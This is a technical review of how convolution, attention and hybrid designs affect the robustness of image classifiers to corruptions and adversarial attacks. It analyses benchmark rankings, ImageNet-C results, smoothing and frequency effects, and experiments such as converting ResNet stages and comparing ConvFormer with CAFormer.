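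The researchers used two training objectives. Classic adversarial training minimises the error on images that an attacker has altered. TRADES minimises the error on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities. They trained 40 backbones with each objective and tested all 80 configurations under five conditions: clean images, attacks under three size limits, and common corruptions at severity 3.

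After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-Base came first. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of similar size, came second and third. All three used TRADES.

The ranking comes from a Borda count. For each of the 30 pairs of dataset and test condition, a configuration gets one point for every configuration ranked below it, so the maximum is 30 × 79 = 2,370. ConvNeXt-Base scored 2,281, or about fourth place on average. The CoAtNets scored 2,127 and 2,116, or about ninth. In mean accuracy over all 30 tests, ConvNeXt-Base reached 66% and the CoAtNets about 63%.

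*A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines all five test conditions in its published rankings and refers readers to its code repository for the scores under each one. Of the 30 tests, six use corrupted images, six use clean images and 18 are adversarial. The most corruption-robust network in the study could therefore be well down the list. For example, a configuration that came first on every corrupted and clean test but 40th on every adversarial one would collect 12 × 79 + 18 × 40 = 1,668 points, enough for about 16th place. The paper does report that accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy more closely than accuracy under any of the attacks did.

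The pretraining data also differed. The winning ConvNeXt-Base had learned from ImageNet-22k, and the CoAtNets from a smaller selection of about 12,000 classes. A ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ordinary ImageNet came tenth, behind both CoAtNets. The medium-sized models allow a fairer comparison, because several of them had the same pretraining data. These are the results with TRADES:

| Model pretrained on ImageNet only | Type | Rank out of 80 | Mean accuracy over all tests |
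|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | convolution | 15 | 52% |
| CoAtNet-0 | hybrid | 34 | 44% |
| Swin-T | attention in windows | 39 | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 65 | 30% |
| ViT-S | attention | 66 | 30% |
| DeiT-S | attention | 75 | 23% |

CoAtNet-0 did better than the attention networks but clearly worse than ConvNeXt-T. The two convolutional networks are 50 places apart in the ranking, so whether a network uses convolution or attention predicts little about its robustness here.

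These ranks depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With only five epochs, the four CoAtNet-2 configurations fell to between 39th and 79th, and the ConvNeXt-Base, which had ranked first, fell to 57th.

### Small hybrids and consistent rankings

The same study concludes that hybrids are the best choice among small networks (5 to 10 million parameters). CoaT, a hybrid with convolution inside its attention blocks, ranked 18th overall with TRADES, and EdgeNeXt ranked 23rd. Both finished above many networks several times their size. But MobileViT, the third small hybrid, ranked 74th and 76th with the two objectives.

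The conclusion depends heavily on EdgeNeXt, which the study lists as convolutional in one table and as hybrid in another. With EdgeNeXt counted as a hybrid, the small hybrids average 1,077 Borda points and the small convolutional networks 645. Counting it as convolutional changes the averages to 888 and 847, which nearly eliminates the hybrids' advantage. "Hybrid" is the better label because EdgeNeXt contains attention, but a result this sensitive to one network is weak support for hybrids in general.

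The study also found that the ranking of configurations was most consistent across conditions for hybrids. The researchers correlated the rankings for each pair of conditions, then averaged the correlations. The average was 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for attention networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones.

A high correlation means that a hybrid which beats other hybrids under attack also tends to beat them on corrupted images. It does not mean that hybrids lose less accuracy to corruption. The hybrid group also has only six backbones, and they vary widely, from MobileViT to CoAtNet-2. If the large ones score higher than the small ones under every condition, the correlation will be high whatever operators they contain.

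### Other hybrids on ImageNet-C

The comparison by Hesse and colleagues is the broadest source of scores on ImageNet-C itself. It includes several hybrids from after 2020 that place attention in different parts of the network. The models below have 21 to 39 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Where the attention is | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
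| ConvNeXt-T | none | 29 million | 83% | 65% |
| Swin-T | all stages, in windows | 28 million | 81% | 66% |
| LeViT-384 | everywhere after a convolutional stem | 39 million | 83% | 67% |
| FastViT-SA24 | last stage | 22 million | 83% | 69% |
| DeiT-S | every block | 22 million | 80% | 71% |
| ConViT-S | every block, mixed with position | 28 million | 81% | 73% |
| TinyViT-21M | all stages after the first, in windows | 21 million | 83% | 73% |

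The four hybrids (LeViT, FastViT, ConViT and TinyViT) keep 67% to 73% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and their ranking does not follow where they place attention. TinyViT and ConViT tie for the highest retention, although TinyViT uses convolution in its first stage and ConViT uses attention from the first block. LeViT also begins with convolution, but it does worse than DeiT, which starts without it. Because TinyViT has higher clean accuracy than ConViT, it classifies slightly more corrupted images correctly, about 61% compared with 59%.

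Size affects retention more than most of these differences do. TinyViT's retention rate rises from 64% to 69% to 73% as it grows from 5 to 11 to 21 million parameters, with attention in the same stages throughout. Among much larger models, MaxViT-B, which combines convolution and attention in every block, retains 77% with 120 million parameters, compared with 72% for ConvNeXt-L with 198 million. DeiT III-L, a later and larger version of DeiT with no convolution beyond its patchify stem, retains more than either, at 82%.

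In this source, the values for adversarial and corruption robustness seem to be swapped in dozens of rows for convolutional networks. For example, one ResNet-50 is listed as keeping 55% of its accuracy under attack but only 5% on ImageNet-C, which is far too low for that kind of network. The rows in the table above show no obvious sign of this error.

Papers on newer hybrids often measure robustness on something other than corrupted images. *CoCAViT* (Wang, Miao and Zhou, 2025) presents a compact hybrid that uses convolution in the first stage and mostly windowed attention after it. The 28-million-parameter version scores 39.8% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong; 51.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions; and 40.2% on a set of sketches. Wang, Miao and Zhou argue that convolution in the first stage contributes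 to robustness, but the experiment that isolates this step measures clean accuracy, which rose from 80.1% to 80.6%.

Tests such as ImageNet-A cannot replace ImageNet-C, because they can rank two models in the opposite order. In Mao and colleagues' results, Swin-B beats ConViT-B on ImageNet-A by 35.8% to 29.0%, but is clearly worse on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 54.4 against 46.9.

### Why these scores cannot settle placement

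*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) introduced two networks that look almost ideal for this comparison. ConvFormer uses convolution in all four stages, while CAFormer replaces it with attention in the last two. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) tested the large version of each on five simple kinds of image damage, using 1,200 images in 16 broad classes. CAFormer averaged 0.764 and ConvFormer 0.684. The gap was widest on images that had lost their coarse structure and kept mainly fine detail, where CAFormer scored 0.696 and ConvFormer 0.488.

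CAFormer's advantage over ConvFormer may not come from late attention alone, because the two networks quite possibly differ in training data and resolution as well as in operator. CAFormer's full file name shows that it was pretrained on ImageNet-22k and fine-tuned at 384 pixels, while the name given for ConvFormer includes neither detail.

Heinert and colleagues also place seven networks in a "hybrid" category, but only one of them, CAFormer, contains both convolution and self-attention. Four are versions of ConvFormer, and the other two are convolutional networks with squeeze-and-excitation units. The category's average score would therefore be almost useless for judging hybrids as defined here.

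Hesse and colleagues' results suggest how much such differences matter. ConvNeXt-T retains 65% of its accuracy after training on ImageNet and 71% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K. DeiT-S retains 71%, while the small DeiT III, which has almost the same layers but a newer training recipe, retains 74%. ConvNeXt-T's gain from the larger pretraining set is as large as the whole range among the four hybrids in the table.

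The choice of weights and test pipeline may matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues' figures, given earlier, put ConvNeXt-T's retention rate at 72%, seven points higher than Hesse and colleagues' figures do. The clean accuracies also differ, at 82.1% and about 83%, so the two groups probably tested different weights. ConvNeXt-T is last in the table with the lower retention rate, but would be level with the best hybrids with the higher one.

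## What do convolution and attention do to noise inside a network?

Scores for whole networks cannot show which layers handle a corruption, so several researchers have measured what individual layers do to a feature map. Some of them also draw conclusions about where attention layers should go. They usually argue that attention averages features and averaging removes noise, so attention belongs wherever a network most needs averaging.

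### Noise passed through fixed weights

Suppose a layer computes an output as a weighted sum of its inputs, and each input carries independent noise with variance 1. If the weights w_i are fixed, the output noise has variance Σ w_i².

| Operation | Weights | Noise variance | Effect on a flat signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | unchanged |
| edge filter (a convolution) | −1, 2, −1 | 6 | removed |
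| averaging filter (a convolution) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | unchanged |

The last column is needed because the harm noise does depends on its size relative to the signal. Doubling every weight would quadruple the noise variance, but it would also double the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same. The edge filter is the worst case here because it completely cancels the signal in a flat region and amplifies the noise.

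Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at most 1. Equal weights over a 14×14 map would reduce the noise variance to 1/196, or about 0.005. Convolution weights have no such limit, but convolution can also smooth if training gives it suitable weights. The averaging filter, for example, is a convolution, and it removes more noise than the attention weights in the table.

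The shortcut around an attention layer weakens the smoothing. If the value matrix leaves the features unchanged, adding the input back turns the weights into 1.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The noise variance is then 2.92, and a flat signal doubles. Dividing the variance by 4 to account for the doubled signal gives 0.73, compared with 0.52 without the shortcut.

Independent noise is a fair model of only the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. Fog changes neighbouring positions together, and a weighted sum whose weights add up to one preserves a shared change in full.

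A more serious omission is that noise also alters the queries and keys, and so the attention weights, whereas a convolution's weights do not depend on the image. Suppose the four values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with no noise. The weights in the table give an output of 2.8. If noise in the queries and keys moves the largest weight to the second position, the output falls to 0.4. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found such shifts in trained networks. Nearly all positions attended to the same few tokens, and Gaussian noise in the image could change that set of tokens entirely.

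### Why the order of layers could matter

With fixed weights alone, placement would make no difference. The averaging filter followed by the edge filter is equivalent to a single filter with weights −1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 and −1/3, which gives a noise variance of 0.44. The reverse order gives exactly the same filter. (Multiplying the separate variances, 0.33 × 6, would wrongly give 2, because noise is no longer independent after the first filter.)

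The order of the layers matters when there are nonlinear functions between them, which is a reason to smooth early. Suppose the signal is zero and the noise at each position is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaging many positions gives roughly zero. But if a function first replaces the negative numbers with zero, the average is about 0.5, and further averaging cannot remove that error.

Downsampling is a reason to smooth at the end of each stage instead, just before the feature map shrinks. A layer that keeps every second position loses the information at the others unless an earlier layer has already mixed it into their neighbours. Both arguments apply to any layer that averages, whether it uses attention or convolution.

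### The proof that attention smooths

A low-pass filter weakens fast changes across a feature map and keeps slow ones, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. For a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, the low-pass averaging filter reduces the amplitude to a third, and the high-pass edge filter multiplies it by four.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, in the sense that applying it repeatedly makes everything except the average over positions negligible. All positions then end up with the same features. The proof depends on the weights being positive and adding up to one for each output. Applying the averaging filter repeatedly has the same result.

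The theorem describes the limit of many applications of attention, but a single application can enlarge the non-constant part of the features. For example, suppose four positions have the features 1, 0, 0, 0. If the first two positions put nearly all their weight on the first, and the last two on the third, the output is close to 1, 1, 0, 0. The squared differences from the mean add up to about 1, compared with 0.75 before. Wang and colleagues also derived a bound for one layer, but it is loose. With 196 positions, attention scores between −1 and 1, and a value matrix that doesn't lengthen any vector, the bound allows the non-constant part to grow 2.7-fold.

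They argued that shortcuts and feed-forward layers slow the loss of high frequencies in a deep ViT but cannot prevent it. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) showed that the loss is not inevitable. In its simplified layer, with fixed attention and a shortcut, whether high frequencies are lost depends on the value and output matrices. These matrices can make the layer subtract its weighted average from the input instead of adding it. Subtracting the averaging filter's output, for example, leaves the weights −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which are the edge filter's weights divided by three.

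Dovonon and colleagues also measured how the layers of trained networks change the ratio of the non-constant part to the constant part:

| Network | Change from attention | Change from feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.165 | +0.425 |
| ViT-S | −0.123 | +0.175 |
| ViT-B | −0.535 | +0.061 |
| DeiT-B | −0.961 | +0.258 |
| ViT-L | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT III-L | −1.012 | −0.604 |

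Attention lowered the ratio in five of the six networks and left it almost unchanged in ViT-L. Feed-forward layers raised it in all but DeiT III-L. Trained attention therefore usually smooths, but the softmax does not guarantee smoothing.

### Frequencies and variance in trained networks

Park and Kim made more detailed measurements, layer by layer. They used a Fourier transform to split feature maps into patterns that repeat at different spacings, then compared the amplitude of the highest-frequency pattern, which alternates from one position to the next, with that of the constant part. In a ViT on ImageNet, attention layers almost always reduced the relative amplitude of high frequencies, and feed-forward layers increased it. Attention generally had the same effect in PiT, a ViT with several stages, and in Swin, which confines attention to windows. The convolutions in a ResNet amplified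 high frequencies.

The early layers of the ViT were an exception, because attention amplified high frequencies there too. Park and Kim suggest that this supports hybrids with convolution early and attention late. The measurement supports the weaker prediction that replacing early attention with convolution may change little if the two already act alike. It also undermines the case for using early attention to filter noise, since early attention did not smooth features in this network.

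Park and Kim also measured feature variance, or how much features differ between positions. Attention tended to lower it, while convolutions and feed-forward layers raised it. In the ResNet, variance peaked at the end of each stage, so they proposed putting attention there and later built AlterNet on that rule. The rule differs from late placement because it also puts attention at the end of earlier stages. In Swin's third stage, however, attention held back the rise in variance at the beginning but not at the end, where the rule would put it.

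These measurements use ordinary test images, so lower variance can reflect the loss of edges and textures that the classifier may need, rather than a reduction in noise. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) treats attention's low-pass behaviour as a limitation for tasks that need a prediction at every pixel, and adds a complementary high-pass filter to each attention layer.

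The contrast between attention and convolution is also less clear than it looks, because some of the increase in high frequencies in a ResNet may not come from its convolution kernels. Feed-forward layers raise high frequencies too, even though they do not combine positions and so cannot be spatial filters. Their nonlinear function can create sharper patterns, or they can give more weight to channels that already contain fine detail. The same effects may occur in a ResNet.

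Information about high frequencies does not steadily decrease with depth either. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) trained linear models to predict, from a network's features, how an image's energy was divided among 12 frequency bands. They tested CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. In every band, predictions were best from features at middle depth and worse from those at the output. This is compatible with smoothing across positions, because a channel can record that an image contains fine texture without reproducing the texture.

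### Noise in one frequency band

To see which frequencies cause errors, Park and Kim added random noise, filtered to a narrow band of frequencies, to test images. They repeated this across the spectrum and recorded the drop in accuracy. ResNet was weak against high-frequency noise and ViT against low-frequency noise.

*Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (Park and Kim, 2021) reports a less simple boundary in a similar test of ResNet-50. The network was particularly vulnerable to noise that repeated about every six pixels but resisted noise that repeated about every three. Park and Kim explain that a 3×3 convolution averages out patterns smaller than its kernel. By that account, convolution itself gave the ResNet some protection against fine noise.

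ViT's resistance to high frequencies may not come from attention either. Its patchify stem combines 256 pixels per channel before the first attention layer, so it could remove fine noise if its weights vary smoothly. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that in versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, the convolutional embedding layer had shifted towards low-pass filtering and the first attention block had become nearly insensitive to the input. An ordinary ViT may not learn this filtering without adversarial training.

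If the band test explained robustness on ImageNet-C, a ViT should have its largest advantage on noise and do relatively badly on fog and contrast, which mostly alter slow variations in brightness. Zhou and colleagues provide accuracies for DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | DeiT-S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.2% | 57.2% | 15.0 points |
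| defocus blur | 40.1% | 48.9% | 8.8 points |
| frost | 42.3% | 60.7% | 18.4 points |
| contrast | 51.7% | 63.7% | 12.0 points |
| fog | 53.9% | 61.1% | 7.2 points |
| brightness | 71.6% | 73.6% | 2.0 points |

Sensitivity to frequency explains at most part of the pattern. DeiT-S leads by more on noise than on fog, but it also leads by 12 points on contrast, and its lead on frost is the largest in the table.

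*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) likewise found that adversarial attacks on Vision Transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

The band test compares whole networks, so it doesn't directly predict where the attention layers should go. Park and Kim infer that convolution and attention are complementary. A hybrid might combine their strengths, but judging from this test alone, it could just as well inherit the weaknesses of both.

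### Removing layers from trained networks

Park and Kim tested the effect of position most directly by deleting one layer at a time from a trained network and measuring the loss of accuracy. They removed a 3×3 convolution from a block in ResNet, and either an attention layer or a feed-forward layer in Swin, PiT and ViT.

Deleting a convolution from ResNet did more damage at the beginning of a stage than at the end, and more in early stages than in late ones. In Swin, deleting a feed-forward layer hurt at the beginning of a stage, while deleting attention did serious damage at the end. The damage rose and fell once per stage. This pattern is the clearest support for ending every stage with attention, and it goes against the common view that only a layer's closeness to the end of the whole network matters.

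These losses were all measured on clean images. A layer could be essential for recognising clean images without affecting how much accuracy the network loses when snow is added. To test corruption robustness, an experiment would have to repeat each deletion on corrupted images and check whether accuracy fell more than it did on clean ones.

Like the test that forced ConViT's gates to 0 or 1, these deletions show only what a trained network relies on. Swin's results are also only indirect evidence for putting convolution at the beginning of each stage, because the layers that mattered there were feed-forward layers rather than spatial convolutions.

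### How Gaussian noise decays with depth

Zhou and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into three networks of similar size, ViT-S, ResNet-50 and FAN-S, and measured its effect after each block by the normalised size of the features. FAN-S is a "fully attentional network" that adds attention between channels to ViT's attention between positions.

In ViT-S, the effect of the noise shrank quickly over the middle blocks, and FAN-S showed the same trend more strongly. In ResNet-50, the effect fell mainly where the network downsampled and stayed almost level through the ordinary convolution blocks, and the total reduction was smaller. The three networks rank in the same order on corruption error, with an mCE of 47.7 for FAN-S, 56.2 for ViT-S and 61.6 for the best-trained ResNet-50.

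Three networks are too few to establish that noise decay causes the lower error, especially since ResNet-50 also differs from the other two in its stem, stages and normalisation. The measurement also leaves out the useful signal, so a layer that shrank noise and signal equally would appear to remove noise without making the image easier to classify.

Zhou and colleagues link the decay to grouping. As the noise shrank, the features at different positions formed fewer distinct clusters, which often corresponded to objects or their parts. They support the link with a derivation based on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing noisy data while keeping what is relevant to the clean original. If the clusters are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the noise is small enough, one step of the compression updates each cluster centre to a softmax-weighted average of the inputs, which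 has the same form as attention.

The derivation shows that attention can perform such a step, but trained queries and keys need not represent cluster centres. The measurements of noise and of the number of clusters may not be independent either, because averaging makes positions more alike and would reduce both, even if grouping played no part in recognising the object.

Grouping appeared mainly in the later part of FAN. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the early stages extract local patterns and could use convolution instead, so they designed FAN-Hybrid with convolution in its first two stages. The late grouping makes it plausible that attention should go in the later stages, but it does not show that early attention is unnecessary, because the later blocks in FAN-S received features that earlier attention had already processed.

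### Changing the amount of smoothing

A stronger test changes how much a network smooths and then measures its errors on corrupted images. A few experiments have done this, but none moved attention from one stage to another.

Guo and colleagues inserted different kinds of local averaging before the attention layers of a FAN hybrid and retrained it on ImageNet:

| Change | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE |
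|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.4 million | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| 3×3 average | 50.4 million | 83.6% | 45.6 |
| 5×5 average | 50.4 million | 82.7% | 45.5 |
| learned 3×3 convolution | 79.4 million | 84.0% | 45.9 |
| average with a learned reach for each token | 50.7 million | 84.3% | 44.9 |

Fixed averaging lowered corruption error by only about half a point, but it also lowered clean accuracy, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. A training penalty that made different positions attend to different tokens lowered corruption error more, to an mCE of 44.4, without changing the layers. This suggests that keeping attention weights stable under noise is at least as important as averaging more.

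The reach of attention also affects robustness. Park and Kim trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with attention confined to small neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods of 3×3 and 5×5 gave similar clean errors, but the 5×5 version was clearly more robust on CIFAR-100-C. The difference is in the direction expected from the variance calculation, since equal weights over 25 positions leave a noise variance of 0.04, compared with 0.11 over nine.

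Smoothing also helps networks without attention. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, found that fixed blur filters inside convolutional networks raised accuracy on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 with these filters has an mCE of 73.4, and *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reached 70.0 with its own low-pass filters. Park and Kim improved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C by adding a 2×2 blur before each downsampling step. Their blur worked best after a nonlinear function and could reduce performance in networks where it came before one. The example with +1 and −1 would suggest the opposite.

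More averaging during downsampling is not always better. When Zhou and colleagues replaced average pooling with a learned convolution that skips positions, their ResNet-50's mCE improved from 63.1 to 61.6.

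## Does attention in the last stages lower corruption error?

A direct test of late attention would replace the convolutions in a network's last stages with attention, change nothing else, and compare the two versions on corrupted images. The closest match is probably the comparison between ConvFormer and CAFormer, which has attention in its last stages. CAFormer has the lower mCE at every size. Two earlier experiments, one that converted trained ResNets and one that put a small Transformer behind a ResNet, also suggest that late attention lowers corruption error, but they are much harder to interpret.

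### Converting the last stage of a trained ResNet

In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli and colleagues started from ResNet-RS, a family of ResNets with updated layers and training, and turned the 3×3 convolutions of the last stage into attention. They wanted to save training time by learning the convolutions first, which take less computation, and the attention only at the end. They left the earlier stages alone because global attention on their larger feature maps takes too much computation.

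Each converted layer is a GPSA layer with nine heads, one for each offset in the 3×3 kernel. The heads start with trained filters, unlike ConViT's, which start with random ones. The value matrix is initially the identity, so each head passes on the features it attends to unchanged, and its output matrix holds the old convolution's weights for its offset. Each head keeps all the channels, which avoids the limit on how large a convolution the heads can reproduce. All nine heads share one value matrix, so ResNet50-RS grows only from 36 to 38 million parameters.

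d'Ascoli and colleagues started the heads with the same mild settings as in ConViT, so the converted network begins as a blurred version of the original, not an exact copy. Accuracy fell during the first five epochs of fine-tuning and then recovered.

Fine-tuning lasted 50 epochs and used DeiT's augmentation. In this table, the arrows run from the original network to the converted and fine-tuned one:

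| Network | Training resolution | Compute (billion operations) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-RS | 160 → 224 | 4.6 → 17.6 | 78.8% → 81.0% | 36.8% → 48.0% |
| ResNet101-RS | 192 → 224 | 12.1 → 25.1 | 80.3% → 82.4% | 44.1% → 52.9% |
| ResNet152-RS | 256 → 320 | 31.2 → 65.8 | 81.2% → 83.7% | 49.9% → 54.5% |
| ResNet200-RS | 256 → 320 | 40.4 → 80.2 | 82.8% → 84.0% | 49.3% → 57.0% |
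| ResNet270-RS | 256 → 320 | 54.2 → 107.2 | 83.8% → 84.3% | 53.6% → 58.6% |
| ResNet350-RS | 288 → 320 | 87.5 → 130.5 | 84.0% → 84.5% | 53.9% → 59.2% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 4.6 to 11.2 points, always more than clean accuracy did. The converted ResNet101-RS also beat the original ResNet200-RS on ImageNet-C, 52.9% to 49.3%, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that self-attention improves robustness more than it improves classification accuracy.

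The smallest network improved on every group of corruptions, and most where blur, bad weather or low contrast made objects less sharp. d'Ascoli and colleagues hypothesize that attention helps to separate an object from its background, citing attention maps in which the object's outline becomes clearer from layer to layer. If attention helped mainly by averaging away independent noise, the network should have improved most on the noise corruptions.

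They also found that the relative improvement grew almost linearly with severity. This is less informative than it looks, because even a constant gain in percentage points would become a larger relative improvement as the images got worse and accuracy fell. For example, a gain of six points is a 10% improvement on an accuracy of 60% but a 30% improvement on an accuracy of 20%.

The converted ResNet270-RS has four GPSA layers in its last stage, and their gates show where the network came to use attention. In the first layer, the average gate rose close to one, so the layer stayed mostly convolutional. In the other three, most heads shifted to content-based attention. Training thus produced convolution followed by content-based attention within the last stage, much as it did across the whole depth of ConViT. Using attention in only the last three of these layers might have worked as well, but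 d'Ascoli and colleagues did not try it.

### What else changed during fine-tuning

The converted networks differ from the originals in much more than the switch from convolution to attention. ResNet50-RS was trained on 160-pixel images, while its converted version was trained on 224-pixel images, with new augmentation and 50 more epochs. d'Ascoli and colleagues also removed the stride that halves the feature map inside the last stage. Together with the higher resolution, this enlarged the final map from 5×5 to 14×14 positions. The higher resolution alone would raise the compute from 4.6 to about 9 billion operations. Removing the stride and adding attention account for the rest of the increase to 17.6 billion.

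Removing a downsampling step could reduce error on corrupted images even without attention. Zhang's blur filters, which change how a network downsamples, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by about three points.

To isolate the effect of attention on clean-image accuracy, d'Ascoli and colleagues also fine-tuned the same networks in the same way without attention. ResNet50-RS went from 78.8% to 80.4% without attention and to 81.0% with it, so attention accounts for only 0.6 of the 2.2 points gained. They give no ImageNet-C scores for these control networks, so we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain on corrupted images comes from attention.

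The results for the two largest networks are better evidence for attention. Fine-tuning alone raised their clean accuracy by 0.1 points, attention added another 0.4, and their accuracy on corrupted images rose by about five points. But augmentation can change corruption robustness without raising clean accuracy. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with two additional kinds of augmentation, one that distorts images and one that blends pairs of them. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 75.7%, but the error on corrupted images also fell, from 56.9% to 52.3%.

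The largest gain also started from an unusually low score. ResNet50-RS scored 36.8% on ImageNet-C, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 46.1%, even though the ordinary network's clean accuracy is two points lower. The converted network scored 48.0%, only 1.9 points above the ordinary ResNet-50, and uses more than four times the compute. The ordinary ResNet-50's score comes from another paper, so the test pipelines may differ, but a nine-point gap between two such similar networks is hard to explain by that alone.

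One possible reason is that ResNet50-RS was trained at 160 pixels but tested at 224. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran ImageNet-C at 224 pixels for every network to avoid distorting the corruptions. The mismatch doesn't hurt accuracy on clean images, where ResNet50-RS scores 79.9% at 224 pixels, but it might on corrupted ones. For the four largest networks, the mismatch would more likely hurt the converted versions, which were trained at 320 pixels, so their gains may be underestimates.

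Converted networks also did not consistently beat networks with attention throughout. The largest reached 59.2% on ImageNet-C with 130.5 billion operations, better than DeiT-S, but ConViT-S reached 59.5% with only 5.4 billion. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not consistently match DeiT on this test.

The same paper includes a fairer comparison that would have been worth testing on ImageNet-C, but it reports only clean accuracy for these models. A ResNet-50 trained for 400 epochs with DeiT's augmentation reached 79.0%, and a hybrid version trained from scratch in the same setting reached 80.0%. Converting the ResNet-50 to the hybrid after 100 of the 400 epochs gave 80.4%.

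### A small Transformer behind a ResNet

Bai and colleagues were more careful about training, comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S after 100 epochs each, when their clean accuracy was almost the same (76.9% and 76.8%). On corrupted images, DeiT-S had an error of 48.0%. ResNet-50's error was 57.9% with its usual training recipe, 55.6% with DeiT's and 52.3% with the best combination they found.

They label these scores mCE, but they are probably plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors. Their DeiT-S scores 42.8 after 300 epochs, while Mao and colleagues give DeiT-S an mCE of 54.6. An error rate of 42.8% would mean 57.2% accuracy on corrupted images, close to the roughly 57% implied by Hesse and colleagues' figures. A copy of the notes to the code, ecosyste.ms' *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, also refers to an "error rate" over the four groups of corruptions. Comparing these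 numbers with true mCE values from other papers would make every network look far more robust than it is.

Bai and colleagues then tried to transfer the robustness by distillation, which trains one network to match another's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 trained this way from DeiT-S still had an error of 54.2% on corrupted images. A DeiT-S trained from the ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3%, well below its teacher's 55.6%. Since the robustness seemed to come from the architecture, they tested whether using only part of a Transformer would provide some of the benefit.

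Hybrid-DeiT feeds the output of a late block in ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, a Transformer with 10 million parameters. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million, so the hybrid must include nearly all of ResNet-18. Its attention layers therefore probably work on a 7×7 feature map. All the networks in this comparison used DeiT's training recipe.

Hybrid-DeiT beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and by 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, a test set that keeps the shapes in an image but replaces its textures. It did worse than DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues report no ImageNet-C result for the hybrid in their text, and the models released with the code do not include the hybrid.

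Even a good ImageNet-C score would be weak evidence, because DeiT-Mini is already slightly better than the ResNet-50 on its own. ecosyste.ms lists these scores for the separate parts and for the two networks of similar size to the hybrid:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 67.8% | 1.9% | 64.1% |
| DeiT-Mini | 10.0 million | 72.9% | 8.2% | 54.7% |
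| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 million | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% |

The hybrid scores about 5.6% on ImageNet-A, 1.1 points above this ResNet-50 but well below the 8.2% that DeiT-Mini reaches with half the parameters. Placing a convolutional network in front of the Transformer seems to have reduced robustness on that test, but it helped a little on Stylized-ImageNet (about 10.7% against 9.9%).

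In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) got a better result with a similar hybrid, which fed the output of an intermediate block of a ResNet-50 variant into a small ViT. They tested it on photographs of animals after editing the background or the animal's size, position or direction. The hybrid lost 10.0 points of accuracy on average, compared with 11.0 for the ResNet and 14.6 for the ViT. But its advantage over the ResNet came from edits to the animal. With more complex backgrounds, the hybrid lost 7.2 points and the ResNet 6.5. The edited images stay sharp and free of noise, so the result isn't direct evidence about corruption error. The hybrid is also larger than the ViT, because it contains the whole ViT plus part of the ResNet.

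### ConvFormer against CAFormer

Unlike the two earlier experiments, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* reports ImageNet-C scores for both networks it compares, at similar size and compute. ConvFormer and CAFormer have the same convolutional stem, downsampling layers, channels and number of blocks. ConvFormer mixes positions with 7×7 depthwise convolutions, which CAFormer replaces with ordinary self-attention in the last two stages. CAFormer therefore uses attention in 12 of 18 blocks in the smallest version and 21 of 36 in the others. At each size, the two networks differ by about one million parameters. CAFormer needs up to about 5% more compute at 224 pixels and 9% to 16% more at 384.

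These are the results after training on ImageNet alone. The arrows run from ConvFormer to CAFormer:

| Size | Clean accuracy, 224 pixels | mCE, 224 pixels | Clean accuracy, 384 pixels | mCE, 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 (about 26 million) | 83.0% → 83.6% | 51.7 → 47.4 | 84.4% → 85.0% | 51.0 → 46.1 |
| S36 (about 40 million) | 84.1% → 84.5% | 47.1 → 44.7 | 85.4% → 85.7% | 47.7 → 42.7 |
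| M36 (about 57 million) | 84.5% → 85.2% | 46.5 → 42.6 | 85.6% → 86.2% | 48.4 → 41.7 |
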